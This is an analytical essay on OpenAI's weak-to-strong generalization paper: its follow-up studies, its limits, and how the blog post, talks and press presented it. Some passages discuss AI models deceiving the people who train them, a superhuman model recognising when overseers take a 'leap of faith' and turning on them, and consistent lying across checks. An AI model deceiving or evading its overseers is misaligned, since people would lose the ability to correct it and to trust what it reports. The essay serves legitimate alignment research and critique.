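On ordinary ImageNet, the student recovered about 61% of the performance gap, more than in OpenAI's own run. On the three shifted datasets, it recovered an average of 1.8%. On the satellite images, it did slightly worse than the supervisor.

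Besides familiarity, these datasets differ from ImageNet in their tasks and in their much larger gap to the ceiling. In a cleaner second comparison, Jeon and colleagues kept the ImageNet task and distorted the images in 19 ways. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of these distortions.

The results held up better on text. When the supervisor learned from reviews by some Amazon reviewers and labeled reviews by others, a Llama student with 8 billion parameters recovered 11% of the gap, compared with 31% when the reviewers were familiar. A Qwen student with 7 billion parameters recovered 30% and 53%, respectively. The shifted runs also had more training data, so the shift may have reduced recovery by more than these figures show. The gaps were about 4 points or less, which makes the percentages sensitive to small changes in accuracy.

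Jeon and colleagues proposed a remedy in which several supervisors label the data and the student learns how much weight to give each. In most cases, the student gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct answers. On the shifted images, the method raised average PGR to between 16% and 19%, depending on the number of supervisors, which still left more than 80% of the gap unrecovered.

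Material can also be unfamiliar because it is harder. Burns and colleagues looked at this in a side experiment that gave models correct labels, but only for easy items. On chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on the test puzzles as a whole. On the hardest ones, rated 2000 or above, they did no better than the same models without any fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well.

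*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports less hopeful results for language models. It uses six benchmarks, each divided into ten difficulty levels based on how other models perform on the items. Across model families and sizes, models generalized significantly worse as the gap between the training and test levels grew. This happened both from easy items to hard ones and from hard items to easy ones.

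Unfamiliar material therefore looks like a bigger limit now than it did in the 2023 paper. The image results are a particular problem for OpenAI's argument. OpenAI offered the image experiment as an answer to pretraining leakage, but most of the effect disappears when the supervisor has to label a different kind of picture.

### Methods that worked only in some settings

Because none of their methods worked in every setting, Burns and colleagues called them "proofs-of-concept" and did not recommend them for practical use. They also expected that aligning superhuman models would take "qualitatively new techniques".

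The confidence loss, which produced the result of nearly 80%, has remained unreliable. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, it raised PGR on ordinary ImageNet from 61% to 68%. On Amazon reviews, it did worse than naive fine-tuning in all five pairings they tried, with or without a shift. On a set of medical exam questions, it helped a 7-billion-parameter student but made almost no difference to a 70-billion-parameter one.

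One likely reason is that the loss strengthens whatever distinction is already most prominent in the student model. This helps if that distinction is the one the supervisor's labels are meant to teach. Burns and colleagues hoped for this when they wrote that the desired concept should be "salient" to the model, but they also asked how to define salience well and had no answer.

Researchers who work on unsupervised elicitation face the same difficulty without any labels from a supervisor. They try to get correct answers out of a pretrained model, for example by searching for a set of true-or-false labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can easily predict from each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task designed to make this approach fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the hidden rule was that the better poem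 mentioned the sun. The method failed because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested that rule.

Real cases are more likely to involve a competing distinction than an arbitrary one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test the effect of competing distinctions. In one, a model had to pick the correct solution to a math problem from a pair. The researchers added a line in which a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than 2, perhaps because those features are less prominent to the model than a person's opinion.

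In another test, the models judged statements by politicians and other public figures. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, most methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of examples, which matters because OpenAI's confidence loss used the even balance between right and wrong answers. Burns and colleagues reported negative results for confidence losses on heavily unbalanced data. In practice, dangerous behavior may be so rare that almost all examples are harmless.

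To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, and tested how well each method ranked malicious sequences below safe ones. They scored the rankings from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. No method that learned from these sequences scored above 0.75. A method trained with correct labels on a separate, much easier task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. But unbalanced data didn't always hurt. On math problems, some methods did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

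None of these tests included weak-to-strong training itself, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, but they note that weak-to-strong methods rely on confidence losses similar to the techniques they tested. A weak supervisor's labels also carry some information about which distinction matters, and unsupervised methods lack that information. So the results are a reason to doubt the confidence loss on messier data, but they don't measure how badly it would perform.

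The evidence on methods has made this limit look larger. It is also relevant to whether anyone can estimate a student's errors without correct labels, a question Burns and colleagues left open. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no such labels exist, a method could fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were serious.

### From a reward model to a trained assistant

In the reward-modeling experiments, where results were weakest, Burns and colleagues did not train an assistant with the reward model. That training can magnify the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, reinforcement learning makes that kind of answer more common, even if it hardly appeared in the pairs used to test the reward model. A student model could therefore score well on the test and still be unsuitable for training an assistant.

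Burns and colleagues listed robustness to optimization pressure among the things still to test. They also wanted to extend the work from choosing between answers to writing complicated ones.

Jeon and colleagues came a step closer to training an assistant. They used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to predict which replies people would prefer, and used those predictions to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies. The score was how often another model, GPT-4o, judged the larger model's replies better.

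| Supervisor learned from | Student trained on | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 22% |
| Summaries | Human-like conversation | 57.5% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 41% |

These students trained with no added technique, and each did better than its supervisor. Weak preferences can therefore improve what a model writes, as well as how accurately it ranks replies written by others, and to that extent the missing step looks like a smaller gap than before. But Jeon and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model for the assistant to exploit over a long run of reinforcement learning. Their experiment leaves robustness to that kind of optimization unresolved.

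### What the alignment plan takes for granted

In the last appendix, Burns and colleagues explain how weak-to-strong training might be used on a superhuman model, and call the plan a work in progress. They would try to elicit specific abilities, such as telling whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people, or whether code contains a hidden security flaw. Ideally, the elicited ability would be reliable enough to serve as a reward model. If it were less reliable, people could still ask the model questions one at a time and use the answers to look for a better solution.

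The appendix also lists six assumptions. The first is that a pretrained model will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not be deceiving the people who train it. The whole method depends on this assumption, because it treats the student as having knowledge that training can draw on. Separate research later examined whether a student might deceive its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues make two more assumptions about the concepts that people want to elicit. The first is that a superhuman model will have a concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases as people would want if they understood everything the model does, and that this concept will be natural enough to the model for training to reach it. The second is that either the elicited concept will withstand optimization or alignment will need only a little optimization. The finding that models sorted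 statements by political leaning is a small reason to doubt the first assumption, but it doesn't refute it, since a more capable model might represent truth more prominently.

The plan also assumes that somewhat superhuman models will exist long enough before superintelligence for people to use them to finish the work, and that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. Burns and colleagues suggest, for example, that the student would have at most 10,000 times the supervisor's effective computing power.

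By that measure, the paper's experiments were harder than the plan requires, since the largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Results on language tasks were good despite this wide gap. In chess, where PGR fell as the gap grew, a narrower gap would help considerably. The comparison is loose, however, because nobody knows how much computing power a human supervisor is equivalent to.

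The sixth assumption is that people can make an automated researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are or how to combine different people's values.

Burns and colleagues wrote that their list of assumptions was incomplete and that they did not think the assumptions were necessarily valid by default. They wanted researchers to test the assumptions, work to make them true, or limit the damage if they turned out false. Higher PGR scores would not do this for most of the assumptions. Even if a student matched its ceiling on every benchmark in the paper, that would not show whether future models will have goals of their own, or how quickly superintelligence will follow the first superhuman models.

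## How OpenAI presented the result to the public and to researchers

OpenAI released a blog post with the paper on 14 December 2023. The post's eight authors all co-wrote the paper. In the post, they stated the result more broadly than in the paper and left out several limitations, but they kept the failure on ChatGPT preference data and the warning that RLHF could scale poorly. Some of them also explained the work in their own talks and posts, where they gave more of the limitations, partly because listeners asked.

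### The main claim

Burns and colleagues describe their best result in the paper's abstract, writing that GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and the confidence loss can reach "close to GPT-3.5-level performance on NLP tasks". The NLP (natural language processing) tasks are the 22 language datasets. The opening paragraph of the blog post includes the comparison with GPT-3.5 but leaves out the confidence loss and the type of task. In that paragraph, they write that they can use a GPT-2-level model to "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities".

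People who had used GPT-4 counted writing, coding and answering open questions among its capabilities, but in the language experiments the model only chose between two answers. "Most" is a fair description of the results on those tasks, where the median share of the performance gap recovered was nearly 80%. It is not a fair description of the results on the preference data, where naive fine-tuning usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, or on chess with the smallest supervisors, where it recovered almost none.

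Burns and colleagues are more exact in the post's results section. They name the NLP tasks, describe the confidence loss in plain words, and place the resulting model "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". They also write that they recovered "much of" GPT-4's capabilities, whereas in the first paragraph they wrote "most", which is a larger claim. The text of the post never mentions performance gap recovered (PGR), so readers have no score to check either wording against.

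In the same opening paragraph, Burns and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "generalizing correctly even to hard problems where the small model failed", but in the paper's introduction they write that a strong model's existing knowledge "gives us hope" that it can solve hard problems despite flawed labels. The post's claim is true of some problems, because any student that scores higher than its supervisor must get some items right that the supervisor got wrong. But the students also copied some of their supervisors' errors, which Burns and colleagues do not mention in the opening paragraph.

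The paper and the post also use different verbs. The paper's subtitle is "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision", while at the top of the post Burns and colleagues ask whether researchers can "control strong models with weak supervisors". Controlling a model means getting it to do what people want even where it might otherwise do something else, which goes further than eliciting an ability. The experiments measured accuracy on test items, which is evidence about elicitation. No student model was known to have goals that conflicted with its supervisor's, and none had an opportunity to act on such goals.

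The contrast is less sharp than it appears from the two titles, because the researchers also use "control" in the paper. In its introduction, they ask how weak supervisors can control models much smarter than themselves. But they use the word there for the future problem, and use "elicit" for what they did in the experiments. In the post, OpenAI uses "control" for the new research direction and gives the results in the next paragraph.

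Burns and colleagues write at the start of the post that the work lets them "directly tackle a central challenge" of aligning superhuman models. Under a later diagram, they write that "we cannot directly study this problem today" and offer small models supervising large ones as an analogy. The two statements are compatible if the "challenge" is only that the supervisor is weaker than the model, as it is in the experiments. A reader new to the subject would more likely take the opening to mean that the researchers had worked on the problem itself rather than an analogy for it.

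The post also leaves out how elicitation would help with alignment, which Burns and colleagues explain in the paper. They write that with "much more progress", weak supervisors could reliably draw out a much stronger model's knowledge on some important tasks. That "may" allow developers to build superhuman reward models or safety classifiers (models that flag dangerous behavior), which they could then use to align other models. Every step is conditional, and the experiments bear only on the first. Without this explanation, getting GPT-3.5-level performance out of GPT-4 can sound like a way to make a model more capable, with no obvious connection to safety.

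### The limits in the blog post

A careful reader of the whole post would not conclude that OpenAI had solved the problem of controlling superhuman AI. Just after the opening paragraph, Burns and colleagues say that they still do not know how to reliably steer and control it. After the results, they call the confidence loss "a proof of concept with important limitations" and give its failure on ChatGPT preference data as the example. They write that RLHF "could scale poorly to superhuman models without further work". They also mention "important disanalogies" and explain one, imitation saliency, which is the risk that future models will copy human errors.

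They leave out pretraining leakage, the other main disanalogy in the paper. They also don't mention chess, one of the three settings, where larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. That omission matters because the method is supposed to work for models far more capable than their supervisors. The post also doesn't discuss prompting, although prompting the largest models with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor worked about as well as naive fine-tuning.

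The failure on preference data appears without a number or an explanation of what the data is for. "Still doesn't work" is blunt, and on its own perhaps harsher than the result, since students reached a PGR of about 10% with naive fine-tuning. But a general reader would not know that this was the setting closest to actual alignment work, and could easily take the sentence for a technical footnote.

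Burns and colleagues then soften the confidence loss's failure on preference data in a way the experiments don't support. In the next sentence, they write that they "also find signs of life with other approaches", and name optimal early stopping and bootstrapping. Bootstrapping did not help with preference data, though the order of the sentences would lead a reader to expect that both methods did. Optimal early stopping is the "cheating" method that needs the correct answers. The sentence omits generative fine-tuning, which helped without using the correct answers.

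The post also leaves out two of the paper's plainer statements about the methods: that none of them works consistently in all settings, and that Burns and colleagues do not recommend deploying them. In the post, they write that they can "significantly improve generalization in many settings", which fits the same results but gives only the favorable side.

### Optimism in the paper itself

The blog post was enthusiastic, but so were parts of the paper. Immediately after the paragraph on limitations, Burns and colleagues write that they find their results "highly encouraging". They call weak-to-strong generalization "a widespread phenomenon" and say that very simple methods can "drastically improve" what weak supervisors elicit. In a section heading, they write that the confidence loss can "dramatically improve" generalization on NLP tasks. At the end of the introduction, they write that it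 is "more tractable than ever" to make rapid progress on aligning superhuman models.

The post ends with similar optimism. Burns and colleagues write that it is "now easier than ever to make empirical progress on this problem" and look forward to the "breakthroughs" that other researchers will make. In both texts, the optimism is mostly about researchers now being able to run experiments, compare methods and see scores improve.

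The phrase "empirical progress on this problem" can mean progress in experiments that researchers can run now, or progress toward aligning superhuman models. The results support the first meaning well, since several techniques raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) and a laboratory with much smaller models could run the same kind of test. Whether higher scores bring researchers closer to aligning superhuman models depends on how closely the experiments resemble humans supervising such models, and the differences between the two leave that uncertain. The paper discusses these differences at length, which helps readers separate the two meanings, but the post gives only one example.

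### Aschenbrenner's announcement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the paper's primary authors, announced the work on Twitter the day it was released. He wrote that superhuman AI systems should intuitively "know" if they're acting safely, and asked whether people could "summon" such concepts from strong models with only weak supervision. He also displays the post on his personal website.

OpenAI phrased this as a question, and it fairly describes why the team did the work. It also shifts the subject from accuracy to safety, but the experiments did not test whether a model could report that its own behavior was unsafe. The preference data came closest to testing how an assistant should behave, and the results were weakest there.

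On the website, Aschenbrenner introduces the work as "a new research direction, with some promising initial results". He then repeats the blog post's opening paragraph, including "most of GPT-4's capabilities", but gives none of the limitations. The page also lists the paper as an oral presentation at the 2024 machine learning conference ICML. The broad wording was therefore still there after the researchers had added poor reward-modeling performance to the limitations in the conference version.

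### Burns's talk to researchers

Collin Burns had already previewed the paper in a talk to machine learning and alignment researchers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, published the transcript, dated 9 December 2023. Burns said that an experiment standing in for the future problem should produce results "qualitatively similar" to those researchers would find later. Burns said the new setup met this standard on at least one important point, the weakness of the supervisor, but was "definitely definitely not perfect".

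Burns also described the goal of using only GPT-2 and no humans to align GPT-4 as well as OpenAI already did. He said this would be "a huge milestone", though still not a solution to alignment. The paper's results are well short of it. Reaching it would mean replacing human preferences in RLHF with a small model's, and Burns said the team did not know how to get good results for the full RLHF process. He called this "a totally open problem" and said the reward-modeling results were arguably the ones the team cared about more.

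Before showing the main result, Burns asked the audience what would happen to GPT-4 when it learned from the small model's answers. Someone guessed it would get worse. Burns said his own intuitions had conflicted, because deep learning often generalizes better than people expect, but GPT-4's training rewarded it for imitating the small model. When he showed that GPT-4 had performed better than the small model but below its own ceiling, he called the result "very cool" and said the problem was "definitely not solved by default".

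He was also candid about the confidence loss. He began to say that it brought large improvements on all the language tasks, then corrected this to about three quarters of them. His coauthor Pavel Izmailov later said that two or three of the 22 datasets showed negative results. The two figures are consistent if the loss made little difference on a few other datasets.

Two listeners asked whether the weak labels helped. One asked how good the large model had been before it was fine-tuned. Burns replied that the pretrained model only predicts text and does not do the task by default. The other asked whether the effect was "just a phenomenon of bad optimization". On this view, GPT-4 could already do the task, training on bad labels made it worse, and the researchers were measuring how much of its ability survived. If so, ignoring the weak labels would work better.

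Burns conceded that zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets instructions but no examples, was competitive for the very largest models, such as GPT-4, but said that weak-to-strong training did significantly better for smaller models. He also expected prompting to break down in the future, but did not have time to explain why.

The concession matters because the objection is strongest for GPT-4, the model in the best-known result and in the blog post's opening claim. The confidence loss partly answers the objection, since it generally outperformed prompting with weak labels in the paper. If prompting fails for abilities that people have never demonstrated, researchers will need another method, but these experiments can't show whether weak-to-strong training would work there.

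In the experiment, the researchers knew the test accuracy. Another listener asked how anyone would know, with human labels on tasks that people can't judge, whether the model had generalized as the labelers intended. Burns called it "an excellent question" and agreed that nobody would be able to test this directly.

Burns suggested estimating it by measuring how "under specified" the generalization is. Researchers would look for different ways to extend the labels to new cases, all consistent with what the model had learned. They might trust the generalization if they found only one way, but should not if they found several whose predictions differed widely. He said this was mostly future work.

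The proposal would help if, for example, the labels fit both "this answer is true" and "this answer is well written". It would help less with a model that imitates human labelers. Such a model matches the labels better than one that gives the truth, because it also reproduces the labelers' mistakes. Researchers could therefore find that one generalization fits best and be confident in it even though it is wrong.

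Burns ended with what he called a "shameless pitch" for working on the problem, giving five reasons. He said the experiments needed little computing power and were easy to start. The work was closer to normal machine learning than any other direction in alignment he knew of. Whether a student can outperform its teacher was an interesting question even for people who didn't care about alignment. There was plenty of room to improve on the team's results. He also thought the problem was extremely important and this work was one of the most promising ways to approach it. He said alignment felt "more like a normal ML problem than probably ever before".

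That description is accurate for the experiments. They have datasets, a score and quick feedback, which machine learning researchers are good at using to improve results. But the score that makes the research feel normal depends on correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman model would lack, as the listener who asked about intent had noticed. Burns did say that researchers would also need more realistic setups and a scientific understanding of when the methods work, and that on the science "we still remain extremely ignorant". He did not mention chess or pretraining leakage.

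### The OpenAI Forum event

In February 2024, Burns and Izmailov presented the paper at the OpenAI Forum, an online community run by the company. OpenAI's notice for the talk, *Virtual Event* (2024), used the paper's abstract as the description. Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on relations with outside developers, hosted the talk, and many of the guests were developers.

Burns and Izmailov gave this audience more of the results than the blog post contains. Izmailov explained how to read the graphs, then covered the language tasks, chess and reward modeling in turn. He showed the size of the gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 by giving their accuracies when trained on correct labels, about 62% and 90%. He said PGR reached almost 80% "in certain cases". He called reward modeling "our worst results across the board" and said that neither bootstrapping nor the confidence loss helped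 there. On chess, he showed that accuracy flattened out as student models got larger and that bootstrapping improved it.

Burns added a limitation that the blog post does not mention, which is that the team had mostly studied classification, with models answering in one step rather than writing out their reasoning first. He called this a simplification that the team would relax later. He also said they did not really understand why the reward-modeling results were worse.

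Both speakers often said "GPT-2" when they meant the GPT-2-level model, and the press also dropped the word "level". Izmailov described bootstrapping as GPT-2 aligning GPT-3, which would align GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. He had explained earlier in the talk that the models came from the same family as GPT-4, but a listener could easily forget that.

The analogy also caused confusion. Kilpatrick introduced the work as a way to use smaller models to "observe and supervise" more capable ones. Later, a listener described the plan as aligning a weak model and then using it to align a superhuman one. Burns replied that he didn't quite think of it that way, and that in a future application "the weak supervisor in that case is actually humans". He said someone could use a weak model, but guessed that humans would be better.

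The small model in OpenAI's experiments played the part of an unreliable human. The blog post explains that the model stands in for a person, but it also asks "can small models supervise large models?", and the question is easier to remember than the explanation. A reader who takes the question literally will naturally think OpenAI was testing an early version of an AI overseer.

The same listener was uneasy about the confidence loss, which encourages the student to prefer its own answers to the supervisor's, and asked how it would carry over to the properties people want in an aligned model. Burns discussed which abilities one might elicit, such as judging whether a statement is true, whether an action follows instructions or whether code is safe. He said that experiments would have to show which were easiest to elicit. He did not return to the loss, but the concern is reasonable. Letting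 the student overrule its supervisor helps when the student is more accurate, as GPT-4 usually was on language tasks, but it would do harm if people needed to correct the student's own answers.

Another guest suggested that human feedback would bring diminishing returns as models improved, leaving more openings for dangerous code that nobody could evaluate. Izmailov disagreed. He said a model should already understand harm and unsafe code from its pretraining, and people would only need to draw that understanding out. He called the experiments a "toyish version" of this, on tasks the models already represented well. Izmailov presented this prior knowledge as a reason to expect success, though in the paper the researchers treat it as a limitation, which they call pretraining leakage.

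Burns added that the aim was to make a model honest. If a model is actively lying, he said, it should know that it is lying, so "all we want to do is get the model to tell us". This is a broader hope than the paper supports, because the experiments did not include a model that lies, and the researchers' plan for using the method assumes that the pretrained model is not deceiving the people who train it. A model that hides the truth may resist elicitation in ways that other models do not.

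### Leike's follow-up post

Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote about the method's place in OpenAI's plans in his newsletter in December 2023. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he considered how the method would work with AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, and listed eight possible combinations. In one, people compare replies with help from an AI assistant, and developers then use weak-to-strong techniques to train a reward model on those comparisons. In another, developers train their best model by other means and use a weak-to-strong reward model only to check it.

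Leike expressed more concern about relying on the method than his coauthors had in the blog post. He wrote that he was "not a fan" of the "leap of faith on generalization" that developers would be taking on tasks nobody can evaluate. They might have evidence from other settings and an occasional very expensive check, but no direct test. He added that a superhuman model would probably understand when they were taking this leap, which made it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

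Leike still thought the method would be useful as one check among several. Developers could compare a model's claims with those of copies trained on human labels, with its answers to the same question asked differently, and with what they could learn about its inner workings. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". Adding checks makes it harder for a model to lie successfully, and Leike hoped to make it too hard for even the best models. He also noted that the team had not yet studied how reliable a reward model trained this way would be when developers optimized another model against it.

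Leike roughly estimated how much the method would need to contribute, measuring the distance between models in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective pretraining compute. The team intended its techniques for models less than four orders of magnitude above human level, while superintelligence might be more than ten above.

| Source | Orders of magnitude it might cover |
|---|---|
| Naive weak-to-strong training | 1 |
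| Evaluating work being easier than producing it | At least 1 to 2 |
| Scalable oversight or other techniques | The remaining 1 to 2 |

Leike called the target of four orders of magnitude "a rough educated guess with sizeable error bars". He gave the one order for naive training as a pessimistic case, so the table doesn't show what he expected the method to achieve. Still, the plan could succeed in that case if naive training covered one order of magnitude, a much more modest role than the headline result suggests, since the paper's models spanned about seven. He also wrote that even an automated alignment researcher might fail, because aligning superintelligence could be too difficult or "fundamentally impossible".

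The experiments provide little evidence about these combinations because they tested weak-to-strong training without human assistants, debates or consistency checks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, likewise wrote in *AI 43 Functional Discoveries* that he did not see the experiments "shedding substantial light, in either direction" on Leike's proposals.

### Which audiences heard which limits

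OpenAI made its broadest positive claim in the first paragraph of the blog post, which was meant for the widest audience. Researchers and developers who attended the talks heard more about where the method failed. Leike's newsletter, whose readers already followed alignment research, had the clearest warning about depending on the method.

| Limit | Paper | Blog post | Burns's talk | OpenAI Forum |
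|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak results on preference data | Yes, with figures | Yes, without figures | Yes, without figures | Yes, with graphs |
| RLHF may not scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future models may copy human errors more easily | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methods are only proofs of concept | Yes | Yes, for the confidence loss | Yes | Yes |
| Language tasks were simple classification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
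| No correct answers for checking future models | Yes | No | Yes, after a question | Yes |
| Prompting rivals naive training for the largest models | Yes | No | Yes, after a question | No |
| Larger students recover less of the gap in chess | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Pretraining may make the tasks too easy | Yes | No | No | Partly, as a reason for hope |

The blog post was too short to cover everything in the paper, but it kept two of the most important limits, the failure on preference data and the problem of imitation. Length is a weaker excuse for leaving "on language tasks" out of the opening, since the phrase is only three words and the paper's abstract includes an equivalent.

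The warning about RLHF did not weaken in the same way for wider audiences. The "could" in the post is about as strong as the "may" in the paper's abstract, though weaker than the "will likely" in its 2023 introduction. Burns gave the strongest warning at the Forum, telling developers that the work "really shows evidence" that techniques like RLHF "probably won't scale to superhuman models".

This warning relies on the same analogy as the good news, so anyone who doubts the analogy should be cautious about both. But the evidence for the warning is somewhat stronger, because both of the main disanalogies would make the experimental results look better than results on the real problem. Correcting for them would worsen the outlook for RLHF. A smaller gap between supervisor and student would not obviously help, since PGR on preference data almost never exceeded 20% under naive fine-tuning, even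 when the two models were close in size.

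## How the press reported the result

News reports of the paper in December 2023 ranged from cool to excited, but many shared the same errors. Several reporters drew on the same MIT Technology Review article, and others relied mainly on OpenAI's blog post, so they tended to repeat the mistakes and omissions in those texts. A few outlets focused more on the money or the people than on the research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, for example, covered the grants and left out the experiment.

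### What the researchers told reporters

Will Douglas Heaven interviewed members of the team for MIT Technology Review. He wrote that the announcement "heralds no big breakthrough", called the paper "low-key" and said the technique might be a small step toward working out how people could supervise superhuman machines. AIPressRoom's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to* reprints most of his article, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue* quotes its opening.

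Burns told Heaven that if GPT-2 could supervise GPT-4, that "might be evidence that you can use similar techniques" when people supervise superhuman models. Of the researchers' published remarks to reporters, this comes closest to supporting the charge that OpenAI presented the result as evidence that superhuman AI can be aligned. Burns hedged it twice, by making the inference depend on the small model succeeding as a supervisor and by saying that success "might" be evidence. The small model succeeded only partly. But Heaven didn't explain the two main disanalogies, so his readers had no way to judge how seriously to take the "might."

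Izmailov was more enthusiastic. He said it was impressive that GPT-4 had outdone its teacher at all, and called this "a really surprising and positive result". The word "surprising" fits the paper, in which Burns and colleagues write that it is "not obvious why this should happen at all". Izmailov also told Heaven that GPT-4 had fallen far short of what it could do by itself. Other outlets reported this shortfall along with the good news. For example, O'Sullivan (2023) wrote in *OpenAI’s Attempts to Stop Future AI Going Rogue Has Had Mixed Results*, on the business technology site Tech.co, that GPT-4 "still fell far short of its own potential".

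Aschenbrenner talked mostly about the future, and with more certainty than OpenAI had shown in writing. In the blog post, Burns and colleagues say that superintelligence "could be developed within the next ten years". Aschenbrenner told Heaven, "We're going to have superhuman models", and said that progress was "continuing unabated". Heaven pointed out that many researchers doubt machines will ever match human intelligence, and that OpenAI's team assumed they would surpass it. Gizmodo was less careful and opened its report by saying that the paper "says a superhuman AI is coming", which is firmer than the blog post but no firmer than Aschenbrenner's words. The experiments provide no evidence about whether or when superhuman AI will arrive.

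Aschenbrenner, however, claimed very little for the methods. O'Sullivan quoted him as saying that superhuman models could be very dangerous and that "we don't yet have the methods to control them". Readers of that quotation could hardly conclude that OpenAI thought it had solved the problem.

### "20% to 70% better than GPT-2"

The most widely repeated figure in the coverage is wrong. Heaven wrote that on the language tasks, GPT-4 "performed 20% to 70% better than GPT-2" after training on the smaller model's answers. These percentages are almost certainly performance gap recovered (PGR). The 20% matches the "more than 20%" that Burns and colleagues report for naive fine-tuning with very weak supervisors. The 70% falls between the 50% that the largest students often exceeded and the nearly 80% that GPT-4 reached with the confidence loss.

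A share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling is very different from an improvement over the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test items correctly and the ceiling model answers 90%. The student's accuracy then depends on how a reader understands the two percentages:

| Meaning given to the percentage | Student's accuracy at 20% | Student's accuracy at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap recovered | 66% | 81% |
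| Improvement relative to the supervisor's score | 72% | 102% |
| Percentage points above the supervisor | 80% | 130% |

No model can get 102% of the answers right. The accuracies that Izmailov later showed at the OpenAI Forum, about 62% for the supervisor and 90% for the ceiling, also lead to an impossible score, because a student "70% better" than that supervisor would score 105%. A student that recovered 70% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling would score just under 82%, which is about 32% better than the supervisor.

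Other plausible accuracies would not rescue the phrase. For a student to do 70% better than its supervisor, the supervisor would have to score below 59%, not far above the 50% that guessing earns, because 1.7 times 59% is already about 100%. In general, a PGR of p corresponds to a relative improvement of

p × (ceiling − supervisor) ÷ supervisor

This equals p only when the ceiling is twice the supervisor's score. On these tasks, that would require a supervisor with chance accuracy and a ceiling model with perfect accuracy.

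The error exaggerates how far GPT-4 surpassed its supervisor. In the example with scores of 60% and 90%, a student at the top of the range is 35% better than its supervisor, half of what a reader would assume. The error also hides how much of GPT-4's ability the training failed to bring out, which is more useful to know. Heaven did say that the team measured the gap between GPT-4 trained on the small model's guesses and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. But that gap is only the part the training didn't recover (9 points in the example), and a reader can't work out from it how much better the student was than GPT-2.

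MIT Technology Review made the mistake, but OpenAI had done little to prevent it. The text of the blog post contains no scores, and the paper's headline figures make sense only to someone who has read the definition of PGR. Heaven left out the most impressive of those figures, the nearly 80%, so his article as a whole didn't overstate the result.

Other outlets then repeated the range. The technology site BGR quoted Heaven's passage in *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work* and credited MIT Technology Review. O'Sullivan gave "20-70% better than GPT-2" without naming a source and left out the words "on the language tasks". O'Sullivan's sentence also mentions chess puzzles, so it implies that GPT-4 made similar gains in chess, where students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap.

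The business technology site SiliconANGLE came close to reporting the result correctly in *David versus Goliath reimagined* (18 December 2023). It explained that the team had measured how far GPT-4 "closed the gap" to the correct answers, but in the next sentence it reported that GPT-4 performed "20% to 70% better than GPT-2". The wording in all these reports is so similar that they probably go back to Heaven's sentence, so they aren't independent support for the figure.

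### What the small model was for

Of nine reports that described the experiment, eight named GPT-2 itself as the supervisor. The exception, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, published on the day of the release, correctly described the supervisor as "an AI model on par with GPT-2". Four days later, SiliconANGLE also called the supervisor GPT-2. The outlets dropped the word "level" from "GPT-2-level", as the researchers often did when speaking.

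Some reporters also misunderstood what the small model represented, but two reports made clear that it stood in for a person. The news site DailyAI explained that GPT-2 would "simulate the future human trainer", and *How AI Firms Plan to Build, Then Control, Superhuman Intelligence*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, described the small model as "a proxy for human oversight".

Gizmodo mistook the small model for what OpenAI was proposing to build. It wrote that OpenAI's "proposed solution" was to design small AI models to teach superhuman ones, because people would need a less complicated AI to do the training "on our behalf". BGR similarly wrote that "we'll need dumber AI to align the smarter one".

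This reading has some basis in OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, which BGR quoted from the July announcement. But BGR was wrong to then say that OpenAI had "already" run "such an experiment", because no model in the experiments did any alignment research. The wording of the blog post made this mistake easy to make.

In its first report, SiliconANGLE described the small model as a kind of filter. It wrote that a less advanced network could prevent an advanced one from generating harmful output, and that if the large model answered correctly but the small one classified the answer as wrong, the small model "may block the output".

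SiliconANGLE added the idea that the small model filters the large model's answers, though the word "supervise" could easily suggest it. In the experiment, the small model only labeled training items and never saw the large model's answers, so it could not block them.

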